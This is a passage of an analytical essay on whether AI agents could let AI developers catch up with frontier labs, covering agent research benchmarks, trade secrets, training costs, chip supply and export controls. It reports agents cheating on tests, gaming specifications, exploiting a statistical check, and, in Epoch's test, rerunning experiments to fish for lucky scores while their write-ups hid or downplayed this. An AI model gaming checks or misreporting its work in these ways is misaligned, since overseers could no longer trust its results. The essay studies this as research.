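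An agent training a frontier model would also have few chances to try again. The agents in the Athanor campaign ran 500 jobs in four days, so most of their ideas could fail without ending the work. Shi and colleagues point out that researchers can cheaply repeat a small run until the noise averages out, but at 30 billion parameters every repeat is another full training run. They estimate very roughly that a trial in their own project costs a thousand times as much as one on a model of GPT-2's size. A failed frontier run can waste millions of dollars, compared with 48 chip-hours for a failed attempt at the pretraining task in Singularity-Bench.

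Agents also have trouble working for as long as a training run takes. MiniMax M3's attempt at pretraining in Codex ended after 53 minutes, when the model made a formatting error in a command and the harness treated this as the end of the session. The model hadn't saved anything. Four agents used less than five of their 12 hours for mid-training because they declared the work finished too early, misread the clock or closed the session while training was still running. Even Opus 5.5 stopped early when the researchers reran one of the tasks with less reasoning effort. Better harnesses can prevent some of these failures. Athanor's software kept its agents productive for more than four days by waking them whenever a result arrived, but a frontier run lasts weeks or months.

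Shortcuts are also more dangerous at this scale. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating unusually often on its tests and therefore didn't consider its estimate of the model's ability robust. Researchers can inspect the code and rerun it if an agent games a small benchmark, but if an agent quietly weakens a check to keep a large run going, they may not see the damage until most of the compute has been used.

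GPT-5.6 Sol was much better than its predecessor at speeding up the training of a tiny language model on one chip, but OpenAI similarly said that this didn't demonstrate an ability to "design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs". Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the tasks in Singularity-Bench are smaller than those real self-improvement would require.

None of this shows that today's best agents would fail at a large run. Few people outside the leading companies could afford to test this, and the companies have little reason to publish the result. A follower could also hire a few competent engineers to decide when to rewind or abandon the run, and have agents write the software, prepare the data and monitor the run. Agents could therefore replace most of a training team even if they fell well short of full autonomy.

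## Can agents rediscover a method they have not been shown?

Agents that can do a training team's engineering might also rediscover the methods a leader keeps secret. If so, secrecy protects the leader only until the agents find those methods. No laboratory will hand over its real secrets for a test, so researchers have used substitutes: a published method too recent for the agents to have seen, a public contest with the best entries hidden, and the research questions of papers that weren't yet public.

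### Epoch AI's withheld method

In October 2026 Epoch AI published the first results of InnovationEval, which tests whether an agent can invent a training method as good as one people recently invented. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

With SDPO, a model processes its attempt a second time with feedback in the prompt, such as an error message. The feedback changes the probabilities the model gives to each token, and training then moves its original predictions towards the revised ones. By contrast, the scoring rule that DeepSeek used for R1 gives every token in a failed attempt the same penalty, including the sensible ones.

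Epoch gave each agent 3,000 chip-hours, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. The agent had to come up with an idea, implement it, run the experiments and interpret them. Epoch then compared the agent's improvement with SDPO's:

$$\text{share of the human gain} = \frac{s_{\text{agent}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{SDPO}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}$$

where each *s* is a score on the test. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human gain. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the permitted part of the method, the share fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 did worse. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, the full report on the experiment, puts its share at 2%, which is effectively nothing.

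The agents' own write-ups made their work look much better. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores. If scores vary at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, so a useless method can appear to work. The transcripts show that both agents recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described the methods in detail without making clear that they did little or weren't new.

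A follower who relied on such agents would need someone who could check the agents' results, and a newcomer without an experienced team might not have anyone able to do that.

### Models that already knew the answer

While Epoch was finishing the work, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Both showed signs of having memorised it. They did better than the earlier models but did not match the human result.

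Astra got the highest score of any agent, using a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" but never mentioned the name in its write-up. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. In a separate test, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but Fable 5 also failed to match the original score.

This suggests a leaked description of a secret method would be worth less to a follower than it seems. The follower's agent would still have to get the method working, and it might conclude from a few failed attempts that the method did not work. An experienced engineer who knew the method worked elsewhere would be more likely to suspect a bug.

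Epoch has tested only one withheld method so far, SDPO, and it sets a high bar because it is one of the ideas that succeeded out of the many that researchers tried. Most human teams told to invent a better post-training method with 3,000 chip-hours would probably fail too, so a low score doesn't show that agents are worse than a typical research team. It is still evidence that secrecy would slow a follower, who needs to find the particular ideas that worked for the leader, or others equally good.

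### Prime Intellect's 153 speedruns

Fable 5 did far better in a test published in August by Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models and rents out computing power. The company's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in training a small language model efficiently. In this version of the contest, the goal is to train a 124-million-parameter model to a loss of 3.28 on unseen text in as few steps as possible.

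The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600. They knew a better method existed, but they had no internet access and couldn't look at other people's entries. Each agent had a machine with eight H200 chips, and the longest runs lasted more than a week.

Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closed most of the gap to the human record:

$$\frac{3290 - 2726}{3290 - 2600} = \frac{564}{690} \approx 81.7\%$$

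Opus 5 came second with 2,920 steps, closing 54% of the gap. Kimi K3 closed 52% with 2,930 steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%.

To claim a record, an agent had to train a model with its recipe eight times, from random starting points it couldn't change. The average loss had to be below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the official target. This left roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing by luck. Prime Intellect added these rules because agents in earlier experiments had exploited the statistical test. This time an automated monitor produced hundreds of reports and found no cheating.

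None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful changes mostly adjusted the optimizer, for example by limiting the size of updates, keeping the learning rate high for longer or averaging parameters near the end of training. All resembled techniques in the literature, and nearly every model found similar changes.

The stronger models ran their experiments better. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned a useful normalization technique because of bugs in its own code, and other weak agents rejected whole families of ideas after one unlucky run. The best agents repeated borderline tests and retested failed ideas when the rest of the recipe changed. Opus 5 set a new record by returning to a setting it had tuned earlier. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together.

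Prime Intellect also gave the agents a slightly wrong estimate of how much the loss varied between identical training runs. Agents in 62 of about 100 runs measured the variation themselves, and most of the best results came from those runs.

### Why Fable 5 did so differently in the two tests

| | Epoch AI | Prime Intellect |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Invent a post-training method | Reduce the steps needed to train a small model |
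| Human result to match | SDPO | 2,600-step record |
| Compute for the agent | 3,000 chip-hours | about 1,670 chip-hours for Fable 5's best run |
| Internet access | none | none |
| Fable 5's share of the human gain | 2% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's share | 15% | 35.9% |

Fable 5 had less compute in the test where it did well. It had eight chips for 8.7 days, or about 1,670 chip-hours, although Prime Intellect started several runs per model and continued only the most promising.

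Part of the difference is that an agent could improve the speedrun recipe by choosing among optimizer techniques it had presumably seen in training. SDPO also builds on familiar ideas, since researchers had used both reinforcement learning and distillation for years, but someone still had to think of combining them in this way and make the combination work.

The speedrun also let agents progress through small gains. An agent could save ten steps with one change and another ten with the next, and it might run a hundred experiments or more and learn something from each. Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap in the first 24 hours and needed the rest of its 8.7 days to double that. A new post-training method may show no benefit until several parts of it work together, so an agent that looks for steady improvement has little to guide it.

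Prime Intellect's scoring was also more forgiving. It counted steps, so an agent lost nothing if its changes made each step slower, whereas Epoch sharply reduced Sol's score for this. Prime Intellect fixed the number of runs and the starting points, so Fable 5 couldn't improve its official score by picking out lucky runs.

Small changes in the task or the agents can greatly alter the result. In NanoGPT-Bench, a benchmark by the company Intology that Prime Intellect cites, agents with about 2.7 days on eight H100 chips recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. Even in Prime Intellect's test, two runs by the same model in the same harness finished the first day about 54 steps apart, or 8% of the gap. With that much variation, the test can't separate Opus 5 from Kimi K3, though the variation is far too small to explain Fable 5's lead.

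Fable 5 also set a new best time in a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one A100 chip, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, which compared it with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It was also the most prone of the three to specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose.

In an Anthropic evaluation that asks a model to speed up the training of a small language model, Claude Mythos 5 achieved a speedup of 69.61 times. This is good evidence that Mythos 5 can make inefficient code fast, but it is little evidence of whether the model could find a method that a competent laboratory had missed. A speedup of almost 70 times is possible only if the starting program spends more than 98% of its time on work that a better program can avoid. In the nanoGPT contest, by contrast, the starting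 recipe was already well tuned, so the best human entry reduced the number of steps by just 21%. Anthropic also runs its test on ordinary processors, as Prime Intellect notes, rather than on the AI chips used for real training.

### Research questions with no score to improve

A researcher looking for the next o1 doesn't have a single number to improve, and may not know for weeks whether an approach is any good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of work with what they call shadow evaluations. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model that works on tables receives data unlike the data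 it was built for.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model calls, separate credits for chips, and full internet access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission. They rejected both of Claude's papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents handled all of the engineering except for one bug in the harness, which people had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken chip environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Among the researchers' collaborators, nine of the 11 who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

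The agents also started with sensible ideas, similar to those the original authors had tried first. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

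Abandoning a good idea after a bad test may be as serious a problem for a follower as a lack of ideas. An agent might think of the leader's secret method on the first day, test it badly and move on, as Fable 5.1 did with SDPO even though it had apparently memorised the paper. People make this mistake too, but they are less likely to if they know that someone else has succeeded, as OpenAI's rivals knew after o1.

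Kirgis and colleagues had AI reviewers comment on the drafts, and the reviewers caught many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. A reliable AI reviewer could in principle be used to train better AI researchers, which would weaken this obstacle. But both papers were poor, so the test can't distinguish a reviewer with good judgement from one that rejects everything.

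The agents did not hide or misrepresent their experiments, unlike those in Epoch's test. They tended to abandon attractive claims and report negative results.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own approaches to the same questions. Stronger models than Opus 4.8 were available by the time the paper came out. However, repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in its own harness produced nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that the model or software caused them.

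### Secrets that agents can already find

Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on steadily improving results on a known measure. The answer matters a lot for how well secrecy can slow the spread of capability, because agents are already good at the second kind of work.

Keeping a learning-rate schedule, optimizer settings or a combination of published techniques secret therefore gives a laboratory little protection if a follower can test alternatives with little compute. The follower only needs to find choices that work about as well. Kimi K3's result in the speedrun shows that a follower could do some of this with a downloadable model. The agents are also improving quickly. After 24 hours of the speedrun, GPT-5.5 had closed 8% of the gap, while its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had closed 19%.

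Tuning is harder to reproduce when the results depend on scale. Prime Intellect is unsure whether methods found in the speedrun would help in real training. Some do. Developers of much larger models have adopted the Muon optimizer, which came out of the nanoGPT contest and which Opus 5.5 used in Singularity-Bench. But a follower with twenty promising changes from small experiments would have to pay for larger runs to learn which ones still help at scale. If a leader has already done those runs and keeps the results secret, including which changes failed, followers would have to spend a lot of compute to learn the same things.

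### Secrets that have held up so far

Agents have done worst at finding unfamiliar ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026), released in November, compared research proposals by AI agents with the work of human research communities. The agents averaged 18% of the human level at matching ideas that people had pursued and 26% at drawing on the same earlier papers. No group of agents reached half the human level on either measure, with any model or in any research area.

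The agents given the most information about a field usually did worst at matching its citations. The gap was narrowest in research on automating research, a new and small field, and widest in machine-learning systems and code generation, which both matter for training pipelines. An idea that nobody has pursued can still be good, but the unmatched proposals in *IdeaTaste* fell especially far behind human papers in execution.

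Agents are also poor judges of what is new. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) found that Claude Code repeatedly treated a cosine learning-rate schedule, which has been standard for years, as a creative breakthrough. Agents in the same experiments often left chips idle. When an agent found a helpful change in the first hour, it often spent the rest of the run trying small variations on it. An agent like this could use a follower's entire research budget without trying the leader's approach.

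Newer tests gave similar results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), published by METR on 20 November, is an update on models' ability to do AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models kept improving fast on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to this kind of work because success is slow or hard to confirm, so progress on coding may not carry over to it as quickly.

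The leading companies still behave as though their secrets are valuable. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company might redact too much out of caution, but it would have less reason to redact such information if its rivals' agents could easily work it out themselves.

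In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a private collection of its own code, but not the method behind the results. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger budgets, better data and better methods could all contribute to such a speedup. A rival now knows that much faster progress is possible, but an agent can't tell from the published losses which change to make.

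Secrets of this sort may not last long, even if an agent working alone can't rediscover them. DeepSeek roughly matched o1 within about four months, without today's agents. People who choose the direction and leave the engineering to agents could probably do so faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimates capabilities inside Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of that acceleration to AI, but the company's own researchers directed its agents.

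## The price of a training run and who can pay it

An agent that could run a whole training pipeline would still need chips, even if it knew all the leader's methods. Getting enough chips is hardly an obstacle any more for a small model, but it is a large one for a frontier model, and it grows every year because the leaders keep spending more.

### Three training runs

Hugo Vergnes trained a language model with 3.8 billion parameters on 65.3 billion tokens and reported a cost of $998. By the usual formula, the run took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At Vergnes's price per operation, that would cost

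$$998 \times \frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{1.5 \times 10^{21}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{8}\ \text{dollars}$$

or about $330 million.

DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek used to make R1, lies between the two. DeepSeek reported that the final run took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of NVIDIA's H100 for the Chinese market. It assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives the well-known figure of $5.6 million.

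| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Cost | Cost per 10¹⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vergnes's 3.8-billion-parameter model | 1.5 × 10²¹ | $998 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3, final run | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $5.6 million | $1.70 |
| Grok 4, at Vergnes's unit price | 5 × 10²⁶ | $330 million | $0.67 |
| Grok 4, at DeepSeek's unit price | 5 × 10²⁶ | $850 million | $1.70 |

Vergnes paid much less per operation than DeepSeek assumed. At $2 an hour, his $998 would have bought 499 chip-hours, and each chip would have had to sustain about 8.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, two and a half times what DeepSeek got from its H800s. He probably had newer chips, a lower hourly rate or both.

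Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that separates these factors:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{F}{R \times U \times 3600} \times P$$

Here *F* is the FLOP in the run, *R* is the chip's top speed in operations per second, *U* is the fraction of that speed it sustains, and *P* is the price of a chip-hour. The estimate for Chinese companies using H800s assumes an *R* of 9.89 × 10¹⁴, a *U* of 15% to 35% in pretraining, and a *P* of $1.50 to $3. With those numbers, a run of Grok 4's size would cost between $600 million and $2.8 billion.

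An experienced American developer would pay less, about $690 million if each of its chips sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and cost $2 an hour. But most leading developers own their chips or have private rental deals, and *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that estimates based on public cloud prices are about twice as high as more detailed ones. Halving the figure gives roughly $350 million. The simple extrapolation from Vergnes's run is therefore about right for an efficient developer with cheap access to chips, but much too low for a newcomer who rents.

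An agent's engineering skill would also reduce how much a developer spends on compute. By the formula, at $2 an hour, raising *U* from 15% to 35% would cut the cost of a Grok 4-sized run from $1.9 billion to $800 million. Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 put the value of skill to a newcomer at several million dollars, but for a frontier run it could be around a billion.

A newcomer couldn't rent what it needs by the hour, though. Anyone can rent eight chips for an afternoon, but finishing a Grok 4-sized run in three months takes about 160,000 H100s, either at one site or at several sites with very fast connections between them.

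Grok 4 is also an old target, since xAI released it in July 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued from Grok 4, the largest runs would now take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP and cost $3.3 billion at Vergnes's unit price. The leading companies don't publish these numbers, and Grok 4 may have been unusually large for its time, which would make these estimates too high. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data center, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s and could finish a run of that size in a little over three months.

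### What the price of a final run leaves out

DeepSeek acknowledged that its $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. These usually cost far more than the final run. Denain and Wu estimated how much three companies spent on compute for research and development, and how much of that went to final training runs for the models they released.

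| Company and period | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Total per dollar of final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

At these ratios, a developer whose final run cost as much as DeepSeek-V3's would spend $25 million to $58 million in total, and one whose final run cost $330 million would spend $1.5 billion to $3.4 billion. These totals include basic research and models that the companies never released, and a follower could skip some of that work.

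A follower should also need fewer experiments, because it can see which ideas worked for the leader. As expected, MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, but Z.ai did not. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a very uncertain estimate for its video models, and excluding those models lowers its share to about 12%. So there is little evidence so far that followers save much on experiments.

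Agents could raise or lower this spending. A good agent might choose better experiments, but agents also run many more than people would. The Athanor agents ran 500 jobs in four days to improve one small model.

Figures for the final run often leave out the generation of synthetic data too. Generating a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter, a third of what training on a token takes. The K2 Team used about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Generating all of them with a model that has 20 billion active parameters would have taken 4 × 10²³ FLOP, about a fifth of the compute for the team's largest pretraining run.

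Reinforcement learning costs more per FLOP than pretraining because the model has to generate long attempts one token at a time, which leaves much of each chip idle. Denain and Wu assume that chips sustain at most 20% of their top speed during this work. Moving compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning can therefore raise the cost of a training run even if the total FLOP stays the same.

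The agents would be a fairly small expense. Opus 5.5's model calls in Singularity-Bench cost $425 for six tasks of 4 to 12 hours each, or roughly $6 to $18 an hour. Running a hundred such agents continuously for a year would cost about $5 million to $16 million. Leading AI companies may already be using agents far more heavily than that. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month.

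### The access effect and the performance effect

The price of any given capability falls over time, and so does the value of having been the first to pay for it. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown set out a simple model of this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget *b*, and the budget produces a model with performance *p*:

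$$b = f_h(i), \qquad p = f_a(b)$$

The function *f*ₕ describes how much compute a dollar buys, and improves as chips do. The function *f*ₐ describes how much performance a developer gets from that compute, and improves with better algorithms. Together they give compute efficiency:

$$p = f_c(i) = f_a(f_h(i)), \qquad f_c^{\,t+1}(i) > f_c^{\,t}(i)$$

The inequality means that a fixed budget buys a better model each year, which is the performance effect. A fixed level of performance also takes less money each year, so more developers can reach it, which is the access effect.

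Pilz and colleagues imagine three groups with constant budgets: large investors, secondary companies, and small groups such as academics and hobbyists. The large investors discover a new capability first. As efficiency improves, the secondary companies can afford it, and eventually the small groups can too. By then the large investors have used the same improvements to build more capable models, so they keep their lead even though any particular dangerous capability still spreads.

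Estimates of how fast training costs fall vary a lot by task. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, an almost fourfold fall each year. Andrej Karpathy calculates in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* that the cost of matching GPT-2, a 2019 model, has fallen about 600-fold in seven years, to $73. That is a 2.5-fold fall each year from better chips, software, algorithms and data combined. Epoch estimates that better chips alone cut costs about 1.5-fold a year.

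If efficiency tripled every year, a level of capability that costs $330 million to reach today would cost $110 million in a year, $37 million in two and $12 million in three. Training an older model already takes only a small share of the computing capacity in the leaders' data centers. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that a single site could do more than 20 such runs every month.

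However, the leaders have raised their budgets. Epoch estimates that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year. A follower with a fixed budget trains a better model each year but falls further behind in compute. Pilz and colleagues expect this growth in spending, along with private improvements in algorithms and hardware, to widen the leaders' advantage.

Their basic model also assumes that everyone has equal access to improvements in efficiency. In practice, smaller developers often lack the people to apply published methods. Agents that could apply these methods for them would make the assumption more realistic, so capabilities would spread faster even if chips got no cheaper, though the difference in budgets would remain.

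A lead in performance also protects less if further improvement eventually stops being useful. Programs have recognised handwritten digits almost perfectly since the early 2000s, so a better one adds little. If a type of cyberattack had a similar ceiling, followers would eventually be as dangerous as leaders in using it. In the meantime, leaders could use their better models for defence, for instance to find software flaws first. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a biological agent that a weaker model helped to design.

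Specialised models can be dangerous even if they cost a tiny fraction of what frontier models cost to train. Pilz and colleagues put AlphaFold's training compute at about 10²⁰ FLOP, and mention that similar biological tools could help develop weapons. At Vergnes's unit price, that much compute costs $67. Compute is therefore no barrier to training such a model, though its developer would still need suitable data.

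### Who has enough chips

At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had the computing power of roughly 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of this computing power, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about a quarter of the total, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad.

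The table shows how long a training run the size of Grok 4's would take if each owner or user ran all its chips as one cluster and each H100-equivalent sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The company figures are for the end of 2025, and those for OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Owner or user | H100-equivalents | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
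|---|---|---|
| Google, all divisions | 5 million | 3 days |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 8 days |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 12 days |
| Chinese companies together | about 1 million | two weeks |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 24 days |
| Huawei's Horinger data center, August 2026 | 81,000 | six months |

No company could do this, because each needs most of its chips to serve customers and run experiments. But the table shows that a large fraction of the world's chips could in principle go to someone other than today's leading developers. Epoch AI thinks the five best-resourced American laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

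Followers don't need to own chips, either. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from cloud companies, and have enough revenue and investment to do so. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to Epoch AI, more than twelve times the $330 million estimate for a single run.

Z.ai and MiniMax are among the best-known of the smaller Chinese developers, but neither spent enough on research compute in a year to cover one Grok 4-sized run at Vergnes's unit price. They could easily afford to repeat older work. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train in total, which would cost $2.7 million at that price. $10 million would buy seven times the compute used to pretrain the largest K2-Horizon model. Easy access to know-how would therefore let firms of this size match the frontier of a year or two ago, but not the current one.

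States are harder to classify. Even $3 billion is a modest sum for a large state, and a government can rent chips, build a cluster or requisition one. But Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, and *The finances of AI*, also from Epoch, puts the upfront cost at $38 billion.

As a rough guess, about a dozen companies could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP within a few months if they made it a priority. They would include the leading American developers, the large cloud companies and perhaps four or five Chinese technology companies, depending on how evenly China's chips are spread. A state with a few billion dollars and a cloud company willing to serve it could also do so. Most of these organisations already have skilled training teams, so agents would add relatively few organisations to the frontier.

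### Export controls, rented chips and smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but it changed the rules several times in 2026. In January it allowed some sales under conditions set out in the Federal Register (2026). A chipmaker could ship to China at most half as much of a product as it had shipped to American customers, and an outside laboratory had to test every shipment. NVIDIA could then sell its H200, a somewhat improved H100, subject to a 25% tariff.

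In July a senior commerce official told Congress that only a very small quantity of NVIDIA's H200 chips had reached China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In November NVIDIA said it would stop selling the H200 in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

In May the Commerce Department clarified that exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operates, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain. Chinese developers could still rent time on other companies' chips abroad, for instance in Malaysia. A rule of 19 November closed most of this gap by treating remote access to powerful AI chips as an export. Cloud companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis*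 (2026), a news summary of the research firm's analysis. The firm expects Chinese laboratories to do more of their training at home and run finished models overseas.

It is too early to measure the new rule's effect on training. The older controls seem to have greatly reduced the number of chips China has. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million for NVIDIA, according to Epoch AI. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay at around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028.

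Sales of the H200 to China could have changed this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, calculates that three million H200s would have given China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028.

Smuggling makes the official numbers less reliable. Epoch cited an earlier estimate that more than 100,000 restricted NVIDIA chips reached China in 2024, and doubted that the number of smuggled chips would reach millions. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total much higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents using 1.9 gigawatts. At the same ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch's count of all the chips Chinese companies owned.

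Nanos and colleagues draw part of their evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Many of these goods evidently travel through other countries, but the category includes ordinary servers that China can buy legally. Prices are better evidence of smuggling. Servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is far too much for ordinary machines. This makes large-scale smuggling very likely, but it doesn't establish how much is smuggled in total. Nanos and colleagues also rely partly on private data that SemiAnalysis sells.

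Even by the high estimate, China has a small share of the world's chips. Its developers have still stayed within about half a year of the frontier on many tests, so the controls have limited their compute much more clearly than their models' capability. Epoch suggests that the capability gap has stayed fairly stable because the compute gap has too, and that America's data center boom could widen both.

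Chinese developers are also learning to train on domestic chips. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. The ForgeTrain results suggest that agents could help by improving the training software, but better software only gets more out of the chips China has. Even a 33% speedup, the best in those tests, would close little of the gap with a rival that has more than ten times the compute.

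### Training over the internet

Export controls and most proposals for monitoring compute are based on the assumption that a large training run needs a large data center. In 2026 a group called Covenant AI trained a 72-billion-parameter model, Covenant-72B, on machines in different places connected over the internet. According to Clark in *ImportAI 449*, there were about 20 participants, each with eight B200s, a recent NVIDIA chip.

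Ordinary training exchanges updates between chips at every step, which would be far too slow over the internet. In Covenant-72B's training, each participant instead trained its own copy of the model for a while, then sent a heavily compressed summary of how the parameters had changed. Anyone could join, so software scored these summaries and selected which ones to combine into the shared model. A blockchain coordinated the process.

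The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, against 65.7% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. It used less training data, 1.1 trillion tokens compared with 2 trillion. INTELLECT-1, an earlier and smaller model trained over the internet, scored 32.7%.

The method produced a model that would have been respectable in 2023. But the run used only about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and Grok 4's used roughly a thousand times as much. Clark points out that frontier developers train on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, compared with about 160 here. Matching Grok 4's compute with this method would take roughly a thousand times as many chips or a thousand times as long, and nobody has shown that the compression works as well with thousands of participants.

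Distributed training could help a follower that has access to many small clusters but no large one, and it would make a restricted run harder to spot. It doesn't create any compute, so a follower without chips would gain nothing unless volunteers lent it theirs.

### A tight market

Anyone trying to assemble a large cluster in late 2026 has to compete with buyers that are expanding very quickly. Demand for AI chips "continues to outstrip supply", according to a November update in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

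The shortage comes largely from the use of finished models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the number of tokens the world's chips could produce was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. Even so, supply is growing fast. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, and the largest cloud companies were on course to spend $770 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2026.

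A newcomer may be unable to rent enough chips even if it has the money. Cloud companies have good reason to prefer an established customer with a multi-year contract over a new one that wants 160,000 chips for three months. As agents improve, other customers will also pay more to run them, which raises the price of the same chips the newcomer needs for training.

The November export rule may free some capacity. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since then. Nanos and colleagues mention reports that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their NVIDIA chips, so buyers elsewhere may be able to get large numbers of them sooner.

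## Limiting access to a model that can help train others: Claude Fable 5

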